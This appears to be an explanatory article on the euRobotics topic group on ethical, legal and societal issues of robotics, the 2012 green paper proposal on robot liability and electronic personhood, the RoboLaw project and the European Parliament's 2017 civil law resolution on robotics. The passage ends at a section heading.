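# The euRobotics topic group on ethical, legal and societal issues of robotics

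## What the topic group is and how it worked

euRobotics is the association of European robotics companies and research institutes, a non-profit body under Belgian law with its seat in Brussels. Its members meet in topic groups, most of which deal with a type of robot or a technical problem, such as aerial robots or perception. One group deals instead with ethical, legal and socio-economic issues. It brings together philosophers, lawyers, economists and engineers, who advise industry and European policymakers on questions such as who pays when a robot injures someone, what a robot in a home may record, and what automation does to jobs. The group's short name has drifted from ELS to ELSE, and the "S" has stood at different times for "societal", "social" and "socio-economic".

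A few legal terms recur in its work. Under product liability, a producer must compensate people harmed by its defective product even without proof of fault, but the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Strict liability is the broader term for liability without proof of fault, and a legislature can also impose it on owners or operators. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses green papers to open debate on possible legislation and white papers to propose action. Robotics experts used both names for their own texts in 2012 and 2014, but those were only suggestions from outside the Commission.

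### Two networks, a project and an association

euRobotics traces its origins to two older bodies: EURON, the network of robotics researchers, active since 2000, and EUROP, the industry's technology platform, active since 2004. They did not understand each other well. Bischoff, Guhl and colleagues, in *euRobotics*, a plan for bringing the two closer together, complained that researchers often thought a problem solved when their solution was still too fragile or too hard to set up for a factory, while companies did not know what the laboratories had to offer.

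The plan described the euRobotics coordination action, an EU-funded project that began on 1 January 2010 and ran for three years under the leadership of the German robot maker KUKA. Its two main objectives were to improve cooperation between industry and academia and to improve the public's view of robotics. Neither mentions law or ethics, though the second is close to the reason the industry later gave for caring about them. CEA LIST, a French public research institute, was one of the partners. Its project manager, Christophe Leroux, co-wrote the plan and later chaired the topic group.

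The name euRobotics refers to both a project and an association. The project, a coordination action, produced the 2012 proposal for a green paper on robot law and ended that December. The association, euRobotics AISBL, dates from September 2012, so the two overlapped by only a few months.

The association's main purpose was to act as the private partner in SPARC, the public-private partnership for robotics under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. The Commission and the association's members shared responsibility for setting research priorities, and the Commission drew on the association's strategy papers when it wrote its calls for proposals. According to euRobotics' 2024 strategy, *A Unified Vision for European Robotics*, SPARC had some €700 million of public money and was at the time the largest civilian robotics research programme in the world. The association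 has since become a founding member of Adra, through which it takes part in the later AI, Data and Robotics Partnership. The topic group played a part in that transition. According to euRobotics' page on the group, the group contributed to the research agenda that the association and its big-data counterpart, BDVA, put forward in June 2019 for a European partnership on AI.

### Why an industry association wanted advice on ethics

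euRobotics had largely commercial reasons for addressing ethical, legal and societal issues. According to its *Strategic Research Agenda For Robotics in Europe 2014-2020* (2014), these issues would in some cases do more to determine when a robot reached the market than the readiness of the technology. Laws on what a machine may do, such as whether a self-driving car may use a public road, were often poorly suited to autonomous systems and differed between member states, which put European companies at a disadvantage. Liability was also unclear. A robot that learns may act on a false picture of its surroundings, and the agenda left open whether the designer, producer, commissioner or user should then be liable. It did state that those who take responsibility for a robot must be able to control how it learns. euRobotics expected early attention to these issues to build confidence and so help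 open new markets.

Parts of the agenda did not serve sales. It stated that robots should support human carers and teachers without replacing them, and that they "should not imitate human form or behaviour". The second position is surprising because the association had topic groups for robot companions and for natural interaction with social robots.

The Commission framed the matter in much the same way. In a 2017 funding call (available on CORDIS, its database of research projects), it placed ethical, legal and socio-economic issues under "non-technical market barriers". Rommetveit, Strand and colleagues criticised this framing in *Policy recommendations*, a product of the EU-funded EPINET project on technology assessment. Using the green paper proposal as their example, they argued that the framing treats social needs as an obstacle when they ought to be the goal of robotics. They also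 named the topic group among the expert bodies that help make Europe's robotics agendas, and objected that a fairly small set of people from industry, research and high-level EU policy had shaped those agendas without the citizens who would live with the robots.

Rommetveit and colleagues drew on a review of existing assessments and a workshop with people from the field. They assessed European robotics policy as a whole and did not examine the topic group's work in detail, but their point about narrow membership applies to the group because it sits inside the industry's own association. They also complained that lawyers had to rely on roboticists to know where the technology was going, which pushed the law towards speculation. The group may have reduced this problem by bringing lawyers and engineers together, or added to it by doing so within the industry's association.

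### Chairs, contacts and a mailing list

euRobotics' *Topic Groups, Coordinators* (2014), the official list for July of that year, has 25 approved groups and three candidates. It names Leroux as coordinator for ethical, legal and socio-economic issues and as one of four coordinators for healthcare. EUCog's *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Issues of Robotics* records that in October 2013 he told a meeting of researchers on cognitive systems about his part in organising the robotics partnership and his experience with such issues in the earlier euRobotics project.

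Leroux, a research manager, was the outgoing chair by March 2015. His successor was Vincent C. Müller, a philosopher who worked on the ethics of AI, then at Anatolia College in Greece and later at Leeds and Eindhoven. euRobotics' *Topic Groups and Coordinators* (2017) lists Müller as sole coordinator. Under him the group also had a contact for each of its fields: Müller himself for ethics, Andrea Bertolini of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa for law, and the Utrecht economist Maarten Goos for socio-economic questions. The arrangement seems to have been loose, judging by the question mark euRobotics put after the word "Legal" beside Bertolini's name on the SPARC members' portal.

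The group's stated purpose was to run and support activities among researchers, industry, policymakers, opinion makers and end users, and to advise all of them. It started from the observations that the public worried about robots threatening jobs, privacy, safety and peace, and that no settled framework of policy, law and technical standards existed to deal with those worries. Between meetings, members kept in touch through a low-traffic mailing list that only they could post to.

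### At the European Robotics Forum

Most of the group's visible work took place at the European Robotics Forum (ERF), the field's yearly meeting, usually in 90-minute sessions. The forum is older than the association. euRobotics' *ERF2012 Event overview* (2012) shows that EURON, EUROP and the coordination action organised the March 2012 forum in Odense, Denmark. People from the robotics community ran the workshops there themselves, a format the topic group later used.

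The group held a workshop in Vienna on 12 March 2015 titled "Ethical problems of robotics – actual and perceived". According to euRobotics' *Ethical problems of robotics* (2015), robotics "has an image problem" because people see it as a threat to safety, jobs and a fair society. The session was meant to help roboticists understand this perception and its importance for funding and sales. The announcement has much less on the "actual" problems, that is, on whether the public might be right. Besides Leroux and Müller, the speakers were the roboticists Raja Chatila and Alan Winfield and two officials, Anne Bajart and Björn Juretzki, from the robotics unit of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy.

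Bajart's slides, *Ethical and Societal issues in robotics*, give an idea of how the Commission saw the group. They are apparently from this session, since they refer the audience to "Björn's presentation". Bajart listed the group among the EU-funded activities already under way. She went through the open questions (who is responsible for what a robot does, how it interferes with privacy, whether it will take someone's job) and noted on the last that many recent studies found that robots create jobs. She also described a funding call for 2015 that would support coordination on ethical, legal, societal and economic issues, and a pilot scheme of small "sister projects", worth €300,000 to €500,000 each, in which social scientists would examine the hidden assumptions of a technical project. The officials responsible for robotics funding therefore knew the group, spoke at its workshop and counted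 it as part of their own programme. This is good evidence that the group had access to those officials, but it doesn't show that the group's advice changed any rule.

A year later, on 22 March 2016, the group met in Ljubljana to review its work. euRobotics' *Workshops ERF 2016* (2016) describes the group as being reorganised and "much more active". Müller asked participants what they wanted the group to do, what service would be useful to the community, and how the group could become more visible. Their ideas included public relations, a list of experts for journalists, a questionnaire on specific issues, engagement with politics, and cooperation with Robohub, a robotics news site. Much of the list concerns publicity, which fits the diagnosis made in Vienna. The group's output was more substantial the next year, with a position paper and three workshops in Edinburgh. In 2020 it organised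 another workshop with the INBOTS project at the forum in Málaga.

### RockEU, INBOTS and Robotics4EU

The group worked alongside a series of EU-funded coordination projects, which paid for meetings, reports and networks but did not build robots.

RockEU followed the 2010 coordination action, starting in January 2013 and running for 42 months with €2.99 million of funding. University of Naples Federico II's *Robotics Coordination Action for Europe* lists KUKA, the association itself and Leroux's employer CEA among the beneficiaries. The first half of the Ljubljana workshop covered RockEU's results on ethical and legal issues. Ulrich Zierahn of ZEW, a German economic research institute, spoke on employment, Winfield on a "mindmap and roadmap" of ethical issues, and Barbara Bottalico of Pavia on regulation. The organisers planned to use the audience's remarks in a RockEU document that might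 serve as a reference for SPARC. The successor project, RockEU2, also covered regulation. According to RockEU2's CORDIS entry, RockEU created the association, which cannot be quite right because the association was already four months old when RockEU started.

INBOTS (Inclusive Robotics for a Better Society) dealt with robots that work close to people. CORDIS describes four "pillars" of expertise, one of them ethical, legal and socio-economic, and lists participants in Pisa, Leeds and Utrecht, the home cities of the topic group's three contacts. Bertolini led the project's work on liability and risk management. The project and the topic group were separate but had many people in common, so an idea found in both did not necessarily pass from one to the other.

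INBOTS also produced some of the few figures on what people at the forum thought. In March 2019, when the forum met in Romania, INBOTS and a research network on wearable robots held two workshops there. The topic group did not run them, although Müller gave the opening talk at the first. After experts spoke, an audience of roughly 30 to 40 people voted on a series of questions. About 59 percent thought that inclusive robotics needed public regulation, and the rest were evenly split between unsure and sceptical. About 76 percent feared for their privacy. When the second audience was asked whether robots were more likely to displace workers than to create jobs, 39 percent took each side and 22 percent were undecided, which corresponds to seven, seven and four votes. Such small numbers from a room full of robotics people do not represent public opinion, but they suggest that a good part of the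 field wanted more law at a time when others feared that law would hold it back.

Another series of expert workshops, on social robots in therapy and education, held one of its four sessions at the 2017 forum. It too was independent of the group, though its organisers used euRobotics mailing lists to find participants. The series had 43 participants, most of whom had a paper of their own to discuss. The organisers sorted the concerns under five headings: privacy and security, legal uncertainty, autonomy, jobs in healthcare, and the loss of human contact. Surveillance and the hacking of therapy robots were prominent worries at the forum session. The organisers summarised notes and recordings without formal analysis, so the results show which concerns experts raised but not how common each one was.

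Robotics4EU, which began in 2021, did more to involve outsiders. A consortium of seven organisations from six countries ran it with €3 million. According to eeNews Europe's *European Commission project to enable responsible robotics*, the consortium planned to consult about 700 citizens in 12 countries and hold 20 workshops on robots in healthcare, farming and food, infrastructure inspection and manufacturing. It also planned, according to CORDIS, to assess robots with end users and hold a policy debate whose results would go to standards bodies. Its most concrete idea was a "maturity" score for how far a robot meets society's ethical values and its economic, legal and social needs. Producers and regulators could apply the score before and after production, according to the CORDIS description. The project partly answered Rommetveit and colleagues' complaint about the missing citizens, but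 it was separate from the topic group.

### The group in 2025 and 2026

The group still exists, under the name ELSE. euRobotics' *ELSE Topic Group* describes its aim as interdisciplinary research and dialogue on robotics and AI, with the group connecting academic expertise and practice, and cites the Robotics4EU community in support of cooperation across sectors. In 2014 the association complained that laws were missing, outdated or different in every country. The group now places its work among the EU's AI Act, its laws on digital services and markets and a revised Product Liability Directive, which it calls technically complex and hard to interpret. Much of the task has changed from asking for rules to working out what the existing ones require of engineers.

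A workshop at the forum in March 2026 took up that task. Lawyers explained to engineers when an AI system counts as high-risk under the AI Act, which uses of social robots the law may prohibit, and how to build legal requirements into a design from the start, which they called "compliance by design". Fraunhofer IFF's *Beyond Compliance* (2026) lists Bertolini among the participants, along with José Saenz, who had been a coordinator of the association's industrial robotics group in 2017. It does not name the ELSE group as organiser, so the workshop is stronger evidence that the same people are still involved and the subject is still discussed than that the group itself is active. The forum next meets in Birmingham in March 2027, and euRobotics' *Call for expressions of interest* again lists regulation, ethics and societal outcomes among the workshop themes.

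## The 2012 proposal for a green paper on robot law

*Suggestion for a green paper on legal issues in robotics* dates from 31 December 2012, the last day of the euRobotics coordination action. Its main authors were Christophe Leroux, who was listed first and later chaired the topic group, and Labruto, from the Italian aircraft maker Alenia Aermacchi. They worked with lawyers from the University of Pavia, including Chiara Boscarato, and from the robot law centre at the University of Würzburg. A short notice from Würzburg, *Suggestion for a green paper on the legal framework for robotics* (2013), confirms the centre's involvement.

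Leroux and his co-authors wanted to start a conversation between lawyers and roboticists that might lead to European legislation. They presented an early version of the proposal at the 2012 forum in Odense and described it as the forerunner of a white paper. They said it had no official status, but *Mind the gaps! EU and the makings of robot autonomy*, by Rommetveit, Gunnarsdóttir and colleagues, treats the exercise as unusual because, although industry routinely lobbies in Brussels, an EU-funded project under an industry platform does not normally draft the documents that precede a law. The paper describes both main authors as industry representatives, which fits Labruto better than Leroux, who worked for a public research institute. A separate project, RoboLaw, later produced the white paper.

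Two papers for a 2012 robotics conference, both co-authored by Leroux and Labruto, give an idea of what each law group contributed. In *Robots, market and civil liability*, Santosuosso, Boscarato and colleagues from Pavia (2012) examined whether existing European rules on consumer markets and liability could cope with robots. They also considered how far a robot could count as a legal subject, perhaps because they expected machines to overtake human abilities within a few decades. In *Issues of privacy and electronic personhood in robotics*, Günther, Löffler and colleagues from Würzburg (2012) discussed privacy and the robot's legal status, and introduced the concept of electronic personhood. The concept therefore seems to have entered euRobotics through the Würzburg lawyers.

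### Replacing "robot" with "device"

Leroux and Labruto also wrote a companion assessment of ethical, legal and societal issues. Its stated purpose was to help European robotics develop and to address people's worries about robots. To decide which issues to include, they took a statement of each one and replaced "robot" with "device" and "robotics" with "technology". They kept the issue only if this made it disappear, which showed that it was specific to robots and not a problem of technology in general. Rommetveit, van Dijk and Gunnarsdóttir (2019) quote this test in *Make Way for the Robots!*, a study of how Europe's robotics policy took shape.

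Leroux and Labruto tested whether a legal concern was specific to robots by replacing the word "robot" with "device" and checking whether the concern remained. For example, a care robot with a camera may film an elderly woman in her bedroom without her consent, but a phone or a baby monitor can do the same, so privacy did not count as specific to robots. They applied the test to assistive robots, security robots, toys, sex robots and exoskeletons, and for privacy, equality and dignity they always found a parallel in a neighbouring technology. Liability was different because it is unclear who should answer for an injury caused by behaviour that a robot learned after it left the factory. An ordinary device does not raise this problem because it does not learn.

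This is somewhat reasonable, because data protection law already applies to cameras of every kind and a paper on robot law need not repeat it. But the result depends heavily on how the issue is worded. "Who pays when a robot injures someone?" still makes sense after the replacement, just as the privacy question does, so the same test should have excluded liability too. Liability stayed because the proposal described it in terms of autonomy. The proposal could have described privacy the same way, since a robot that decides for itself which rooms to enter and what to look at poses a problem that a fixed camera does not.

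The test also let Leroux and Labruto treat human rights as ethical matters, separate from the legal ones. This classification is odd, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes privacy and dignity binding law. At least some of their collaborators must not have seen privacy as a side issue, because Günther and colleagues, including Leroux and Labruto, called it one of the crucial problems that same year.

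### Who pays when a robot gets out

The liability section was an extract from a chapter that Boscarato published in 2011. She reasoned by analogy, comparing increasingly capable robots to things with similar abilities that the law already deals with, and borrowing the rules for those things.

The first of these rules, on defective products, was EU law under a 1985 directive. For the later ones, Rommetveit and colleagues cite articles of a "European Civil Code", which does not exist. The articles come from the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a set of model rules for private law that a group of scholars published in 2009 under the editors Christian von Bar, Eric Clive and Hans Schulte-Nölke. No legislature has enacted it. The model rules show what a common European answer could look like, but a court would decide a victim's claim under national law, which differs from country to country.

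Suppose a pharmacy owns a small delivery robot, which rolls out through an open gate, knocks over a passer-by and breaks her wrist.

If the law treats the robot as a product, the manufacturer pays when the passer-by can prove her injury, a defect in the robot and the link between them. The defect is the hardest to prove because she would have to show a fault in the robot's sensors or navigation software, and she has access to neither. If the robot was sound but the pharmacy gave it the wrong instructions, Boscarato's analysis suggests that the pharmacy is liable instead, much as the operator of a badly run installation is liable for the harm it causes.

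A robot that can move about on its own is something like an escaped dog. If the law treats it as an animal, the pharmacy must pay, because Article VI.–3:203 of the model rules makes an animal's keeper liable for the injuries it causes. The passer-by must prove that she was hurt, that this robot hurt her and that the pharmacy was its keeper, but she need not show a defect or carelessness. Boscarato also liked this category because the law places animals somewhere between things and persons, making them a convenient intermediate step.

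Now suppose that the robot had learned, some weeks after delivery and without being told by the manufacturer or the pharmacy, that going through the gate saves time. Article VI.–3:104 covers harm done by children and other people under supervision. If the robot is treated as a supervised child, the pharmacy is in the position of the parent and is liable only if its supervision was deficient. The model rules require the supervisor to show that the supervision was adequate, so the passer-by doesn't have to prove neglect. She must still prove her injury and that the robot caused it by conduct that would have been at least careless in an adult, and it is far from clear how a court would apply that standard to a machine.

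Unlike the keeper of an animal, a parent can escape liability by showing that they took care. The passer-by would therefore have a weaker claim against the owner of a clever robot than against the owner of a simple one, even though the clever one may well be harder to predict.

The last step, treating the robot as an electronic person, was speculative, as Leroux and his co-authors admitted. The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum had already asked in 1992 whether an artificial intelligence could become a legal person. Companies are legal persons without being human, and the 2012 proposal used this comparison, even borrowing the label "Ltd". It would combine the responsibilities of the various parties behind a robot in one legal entity, with financial backing and an entry in a public register.

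The passer-by would look up the robot in the register and claim against the robot itself, and the fund or insurance behind it would pay. She would not have to work out whether the manufacturer, the programmer or the pharmacy was to blame, but she would still have to prove her injury and that this robot caused it. Legal personhood determines only whom she can sue, so other rules would decide whether she must also prove that the robot did something wrong. As with a limited company, if the fund is smaller than her claim, she bears the rest herself unless the law lets her claim against the people behind it.

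The manufacturer pays directly only in the first of the four cases. Rommetveit and colleagues also noticed that comparing robots to animals and children shifts attention, and with it liability, from producers to owners and guardians. That would suit an industry association. It need not be bad for the passer-by, since a claim against the pharmacy does not rule out another against the manufacturer, and the animal rule gives her a much easier case to prove. Owners would be worse off, since they would need insurance against behaviour they didn't design and may not understand.

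### Contracts and copyright

The proposal covered contracts as well as injuries. If a robot orders supplies, one can treat it as a tool, so that the order is simply its user's, or as an agent acting on the user's instructions. Leroux and his co-authors also considered treating it like a minor, who can make small purchases but not large ones. A more speculative option was the "electronic slave", which would have no rights or duties of its own but could make contracts in its master's name.

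The chapter on intellectual property similarly began with the robot as an object, outlining the rights that people can hold in robots, and then turned to "robot generated works", which the robot itself makes. If a robot composes a tune, someone has to decide whether the robot can be its author. In each of these areas the authors gave the robot a human quality (creativity, choice, personhood) and then asked whether it should also have the legal status that goes with that quality. They concluded that a strict division between man and machine was "no longer acceptable" and that the law should regard what the two do together as cooperation.

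That is a large conclusion to draw from liability and copyright. One can accept that people and robots act together, and that it is hard to say who caused what, and still think that only the people should be held responsible.

### Obstacles to a market

Rommetveit, van Dijk and Gunnarsdóttir's main objection, also made in the EPINET recommendations, is that robotics policy treats social needs as obstacles. They argue that the proposal and its companion gave lawyers and ethicists the job of removing barriers to European robotics. On this approach, people's fear of losing privacy or human contact counts as a hindrance to robots, and nobody asks whether a particular robot should be in someone's home at all. They call this "machine-centric" and contrast it with RoboLaw, which started from fundamental rights.

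Rommetveit and colleagues drew on more than 300 documents, most of them public, seven interviews with people in the field, and notes from conferences and a workshop of their own. *Making robotic autonomy through science, ethics and law?* (Rommetveit, Gunnarsdóttir and colleagues, 2014) reports on that workshop, held in Utrecht over two days in February 2014 with roboticists from universities and industry, lawyers and ethicists. The most telling evidence comes from an industry representative at the workshop who, according to the researchers' notes, said that Europe was competing with Korea and Japan, that someone had to investigate the issues that "hinder solutions", and that this was why the green paper had come about.

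Rommetveit and colleagues' criticism of the language of the texts is convincing, because the passages they quote are quite explicit. Their case on motive is weaker, because the remark about Korea and Japan is one person's, taken from notes, and the 300 documents cover European robotics policy in general rather than this proposal. The article also doesn't independently support Rommetveit's earlier policy recommendations, since both came out of the same research project. Some of the details look a little unfair too. The article criticises the proposal for sidestepping an ethics roadmap that the researchers' network EURON had published in 2006, but says in a footnote that both 2012 texts refer to it.

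The earlier draft of the analysis also criticises the proposal for stressing the rights and status of machines and playing down those of the people who would live with them. The criticism about people is fair, given what the "device" test removed. The criticism about machines is less fair, because the electronic person, as Leroux and his co-authors outlined it, was mostly a way to organise debts, and neither a fund nor a register gives a robot any rights.

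Leroux and his co-authors thought that few would invest in robots while nobody knew who would have to pay for an accident. Since the rules were complicated and differed between member states, they asked for harmonised legislation, and saw the electronic person as one possible way to settle liability across borders all at once. Their argument was about markets, but harmonisation would also help victims. EU law had already harmonised the rules on defective products, but the rules on keepers and supervisors remained national, so the passer-by's chances against the pharmacy would depend on which country she was in.

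The argument doesn't establish the need for an electronic person. A common European rule making the keeper of a robot liable would give companies and victims the same certainty with much less legal invention. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for its legal affairs committee, recommended a similar rule, under which a single operator would be strictly liable for a high-risk AI system. Its reason, like that of the 2012 proposal, was to keep national laws from diverging. This similarity is not evidence that the study drew on the proposal, since many lawyers have wanted harmonised rules for many reasons.

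### Is a robot more than a product?

Even the lawyers at Würzburg did not think that robots had made existing law obsolete. Löffler (2012), in *Roboter stellen das Recht vor neue Herausforderungen* ("Robots pose new challenges to the law"), wrote that the existing rules were in many cases sufficient for machines already in use, because legislators had worded them so abstractly. For instance, if a robot causes damage in the course of a contract, the general law of contract applies. The case for a new legal status therefore rested on future machines, about which some roboticists had doubts. Rommetveit and colleagues report that one roboticist in Utrecht found it hard to think of any application in which people would want to give up all human control. He or she preferred robots that can at least detect when they are in trouble and call for help. Such a robot always has a person in charge who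 can be sued.

Lawyers outside the project took the argument in opposite directions. The French lawyer Alain Bensoussan cited the proposal and went further in *Et si les robots recevaient une personnalité morale ?* (2015). He accepted that a robot could not have the legal status of a human being, but he thought it was neither a thing nor an animal, and that robots needed their own legal category because of advances in robotics and AI.

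Andrea Bertolini, later the topic group's contact for law, had already argued the contrary in 2013. In *Robots as Products*, he maintained that robots are products, and that acting without supervision and learning from experience are not enough to make a machine a legal subject or morally responsible. He also objected to letting science fiction guide legal analysis, since novelists and film-makers are no better than anyone else at predicting which technologies will arrive. Bertolini accepted that a legislature might have good reasons to change who pays, for example to encourage a useful kind of robot, but those are reasons of policy and do not depend on what a robot is. On this view, if the passer-by can't prove a defect in software she has never seen, the remedy is to change what she has to prove, which doesn't require making the robot the defendant.

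## RoboLaw and the European Parliament's 2017 resolution

RoboLaw was an EU-funded research project on how the law should deal with robots. It began in 2012, the last year of the euRobotics coordination action, and published its *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* in September 2014. Leroux and his co-authors had hoped to prepare the way for this white paper. According to Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014), the project cost €1.9 million, of which the Commission paid €1.4 million. The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa led the project under Erica Palmerini, a professor of private law. *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017) lists the other partners as the universities of Tilburg and Reading and the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich.

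Two of RoboLaw's researchers link it to euRobotics. Pericle Salvini, the project manager, was one of the 19 people who wrote the 2012 proposal, and Andrea Bertolini later became the topic group's contact for law. The two projects also had similar purposes. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, RoboLaw responded to researchers and manufacturers who felt unable to judge their legal risks until it was clear how the law applied to robots. But the white paper was not a euRobotics text. Rommetveit and colleagues point out that RoboLaw's legal scholars wrote most of it, outside the industry's own strategy.

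### Rights first, one kind of robot at a time

Leroux and his co-authors had started from the obstacles to a market for robots, but RoboLaw's researchers started from the rights in the EU's Charter, including privacy, healthcare and the integration of people with disabilities. Palmerini explained why in a paper that she and Bertolini wrote for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, part of *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues (2014). She argued that if a robot threatens someone's dignity or privacy, its makers should change the design to remove the threat. If they can't, they should not make the robot, and the law might ban it. If a robot helps people to enjoy a right, as an artificial hand helps an amputee, the law should encourage its development.

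This approach had more in common with the "machine-centric" proposal of 2012 than Rommetveit and colleagues' contrast between the two suggests. Bertolini and Palmerini also wanted a strong European industry, and warned that robots would otherwise arrive built to the standards of countries such as China or South Korea. They used the rights of disabled people to argue for shielding manufacturers from lawsuits. The main difference is that RoboLaw's researchers could conclude that nobody should build a particular robot, while the 2012 proposal did not allow for that conclusion.

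The researchers first surveyed existing law on safety, liability, intellectual property, privacy and contracts, with case studies from Europe, the US, Japan and China. They found little law written for robots but plenty that applied to them. In Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014), Bertolini gave the example of a time machine invented tomorrow whose first passenger never came back. The passenger's spouse could sue the inventor at once, and a judge would have to decide the case under some existing rule. For Bertolini the question was therefore whether the existing rules had good effects.

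The team also rejected the idea of a single law for all robots. Leenes and colleagues argued that a robot differs from an ordinary object because someone can program it to carry out a task, a definition that includes even traffic lights. One liability rule is unlikely to suit both a traffic light and an artificial leg. RoboLaw therefore examined four applications separately: driverless cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots. For each one, engineers explained how the machine works, and then the team discussed the ethical issues, examined the incentives that current law creates and recommended changes. The team also met insurers, car companies, trade unions and surgeons who operate with robots. It chose the applications partly based on what the project's own engineers knew about, which is one reason the guidelines do not cover drones.

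### Separating safety from compensation

Bertolini, who wrote the liability chapter of the committee paper, thought that product liability was bad at both of its purposes, making producers build safer products and compensating victims. He doubted that it made products safer, because accidents had not increased after the United States protected aircraft manufacturers from some lawsuits. Proving a design defect takes a long and expensive case, so some victims never sue. Fear of lawsuits could also keep useful robots off the market. He therefore wanted technical bodies to set detailed safety standards for each kind of robot, and insurance or funds to compensate victims.

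The American example is weaker than he made it sound. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 covers small aircraft, not airliners, and it protects manufacturers only once an aircraft is 18 years old. Manufacturers could still expect lawsuits over newer aircraft, so they had a reason to make them safe.

Bertolini's recommendations differed for each application. For driverless cars, either owners would have to insure against harm to others, or victims would claim from their own insurer or a fund. Under either option, the law could exempt the producer of a certified car from lawsuits. RoboLaw's researchers in Tilburg, who wrote the project's study of cars, were more cautious. According to CORDIS, they wanted insurance to make liability less of a deterrent to new cars while keeping the producer's incentive to build safe ones.

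Prostheses have few users, which makes private insurance hard to get. The risk is also hard to estimate, since an artificial hand may fail while its wearer is holding a cup or driving a car. Bertolini proposed a fund, paid for by producers and perhaps the state, that would compensate people without proof of a defect. In return, the wearer could not sue the producer. A patient injured in robotic surgery could sue the surgeon for malpractice or the hospital for a machine failure, and the hospital could then recover the money from the producer.

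For care robots, Bertolini suggested that the robot might become a legal person, with its own capital to pay for damage. He compared the robot to a company and treated its legal personality as a financial arrangement, in which whoever supplied the capital would ultimately bear the cost. The suggestion is therefore consistent with his earlier view that robots are products. But he also admitted that insurance could achieve some of the same results, which weakens the case for the more complicated solution.

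### From a workshop to a resolution

On 24 September 2014, two days after publishing the guidelines, RoboLaw's researchers presented them at a workshop of the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. In January 2015 the committee set up a working group on robotics and artificial intelligence, chaired by Mady Delvaux, a former minister from Luxembourg who had entered Parliament in 2014. She also became the rapporteur, the member responsible for drafting the committee's report, and presented a draft in May 2016. The committee approved the report in January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). On 16 February the full Parliament adopted the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions.

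Parliament cannot propose EU laws, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it ask the Commission for a proposal. It used this power to request a directive on civil law rules for robots. According to Parliament's press release on the committee's vote, *Robots*, the Commission may refuse but must give its reasons. The resolution therefore did not change any liability rules or give anyone a new legal claim. Even if the Commission had agreed, Parliament and the member states' governments would still have had to pass the directive.

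In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the Commission to consider these measures when it assessed the effects of a future law:

- compulsory insurance for certain kinds of robot, which producers or owners would take out, as they do for cars;
- a compensation fund that would do more than cover damage by uninsured robots;
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance;
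- a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, and between a single fee and regular contributions;
- a registration number for each robot in an EU register, so that anyone could look up its fund and who pays into it;
- in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then be responsible for making good the damage they cause.

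Most of this would help the passer-by with the broken wrist even without the last item, since she could claim from the insurer or fund covering the pharmacy's robot. Elsewhere in the resolution, Parliament opposed restricting compensation for injuries merely because a robot had caused them, so the limits on liability could reduce what she received for a broken phone but not for her wrist.

Parliament left the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which holds whoever is best able to reduce a risk and deal with its consequences liable, regardless of fault. It also said that, for the time being, a human and not a robot must be responsible. Delvaux was also cautious about electronic personhood. In an interview published as Weng's *A European perspective on robot law* (2016), she said that self-driving cars and drones were more urgent and that electronic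 personhood could be an option later. According to Kalogeraki's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), she stressed in the plenary debate that there was no question of equating robots with humans.

### Whose ideas were they?

There is good evidence that RoboLaw influenced the resolution. Delvaux told Weng that the project "laid the cornerstone of our work" and that she had learned about it at a workshop in autumn 2014, almost certainly the committee's. The texts also support her account. Bertolini and Palmerini wanted the EU to define the "minimal professional requirements" for surgeons who use robots, and Parliament wanted it to define the "minimum professional requirements". Both gave the "highest degree of professional competence" as a reason. RoboLaw's final report and the resolution both state, in passages on intellectual property, that there are "no legal provisions that specifically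 apply to robotics".

The passages on liability are even closer, because they make the same points in the same order. Robots cannot themselves be liable for "acts or omissions that cause damage to third parties". People can be liable if the robot's behaviour can be traced to them and they could have foreseen and avoided it, and they may also be strictly liable. Whoever drafted this part of the resolution had very probably read RoboLaw's work.

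Some other similarities are weaker evidence of influence. Both RoboLaw's researchers and Parliament described robots as lacking life in the biological sense, but Leenes and colleagues took this definition from Neil Richards and William Smart, whose work Parliament's staff could have read directly. Rommetveit and colleagues trace a call for criteria for a robot's "own intellectual creation" to the 2012 proposal, but that phrase is a standard test in EU copyright law, RoboLaw's researchers also used it, and Parliament did not include it in the adopted resolution. They also see RoboLaw's influence in Parliament's emphasis on dignity, privacy and safety, but European legislators would probably have appealed to these values anyway.

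Parliament departed from RoboLaw on a central principle. It asked for a common definition of smart robots and argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it can be regarded as a mere tool. RoboLaw's researchers thought that a common definition served little purpose and that autonomy alone did not justify new rules. On these points the resolution is closer to the 2012 proposal, which also combined an electronic person with a fund and a public register. The similarity does not show that Parliament drew on the proposal, since the idea of legal personality for machines was much older.

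Parliament cited neither RoboLaw nor euRobotics. The sources listed at the start of the resolution include the 1985 directive on defective products and a study of ethics managed by Parliament's foresight unit. The unit also helped draw up the attached code of conduct for engineers. The annex mentions consultation with an unnamed European project on "robotics and neuroscience", a poor description of RoboLaw, which dealt mainly with law and had already finished. The 2012 proposal did reach the committee through a footnote in Bertolini and Palmerini's paper. They cited it when arguing that robots are too varied for lawyers to treat alike, not when discussing legal personality.

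Delvaux also had direct contact with euRobotics while she was preparing her report. According to Robohub's *Major debate on robots & society sets scene for #ERW2015* (2015), she spoke in Bristol in November 2015 at a debate that the association organised with the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Bertolini sat on both panels. Delvaux told the audience that EU countries benefited from SPARC, the association's partnership with the Commission, and in the resolution Parliament asked the Commission to increase its support for SPARC. This request served the association's interests more directly than anything in the resolution on liability. It may have resulted from lobbying, but SPARC was also the obvious programme for a politician interested in robotics to support. Delvaux's participation in the debate does not show what she took from it.

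### The case against electronic persons

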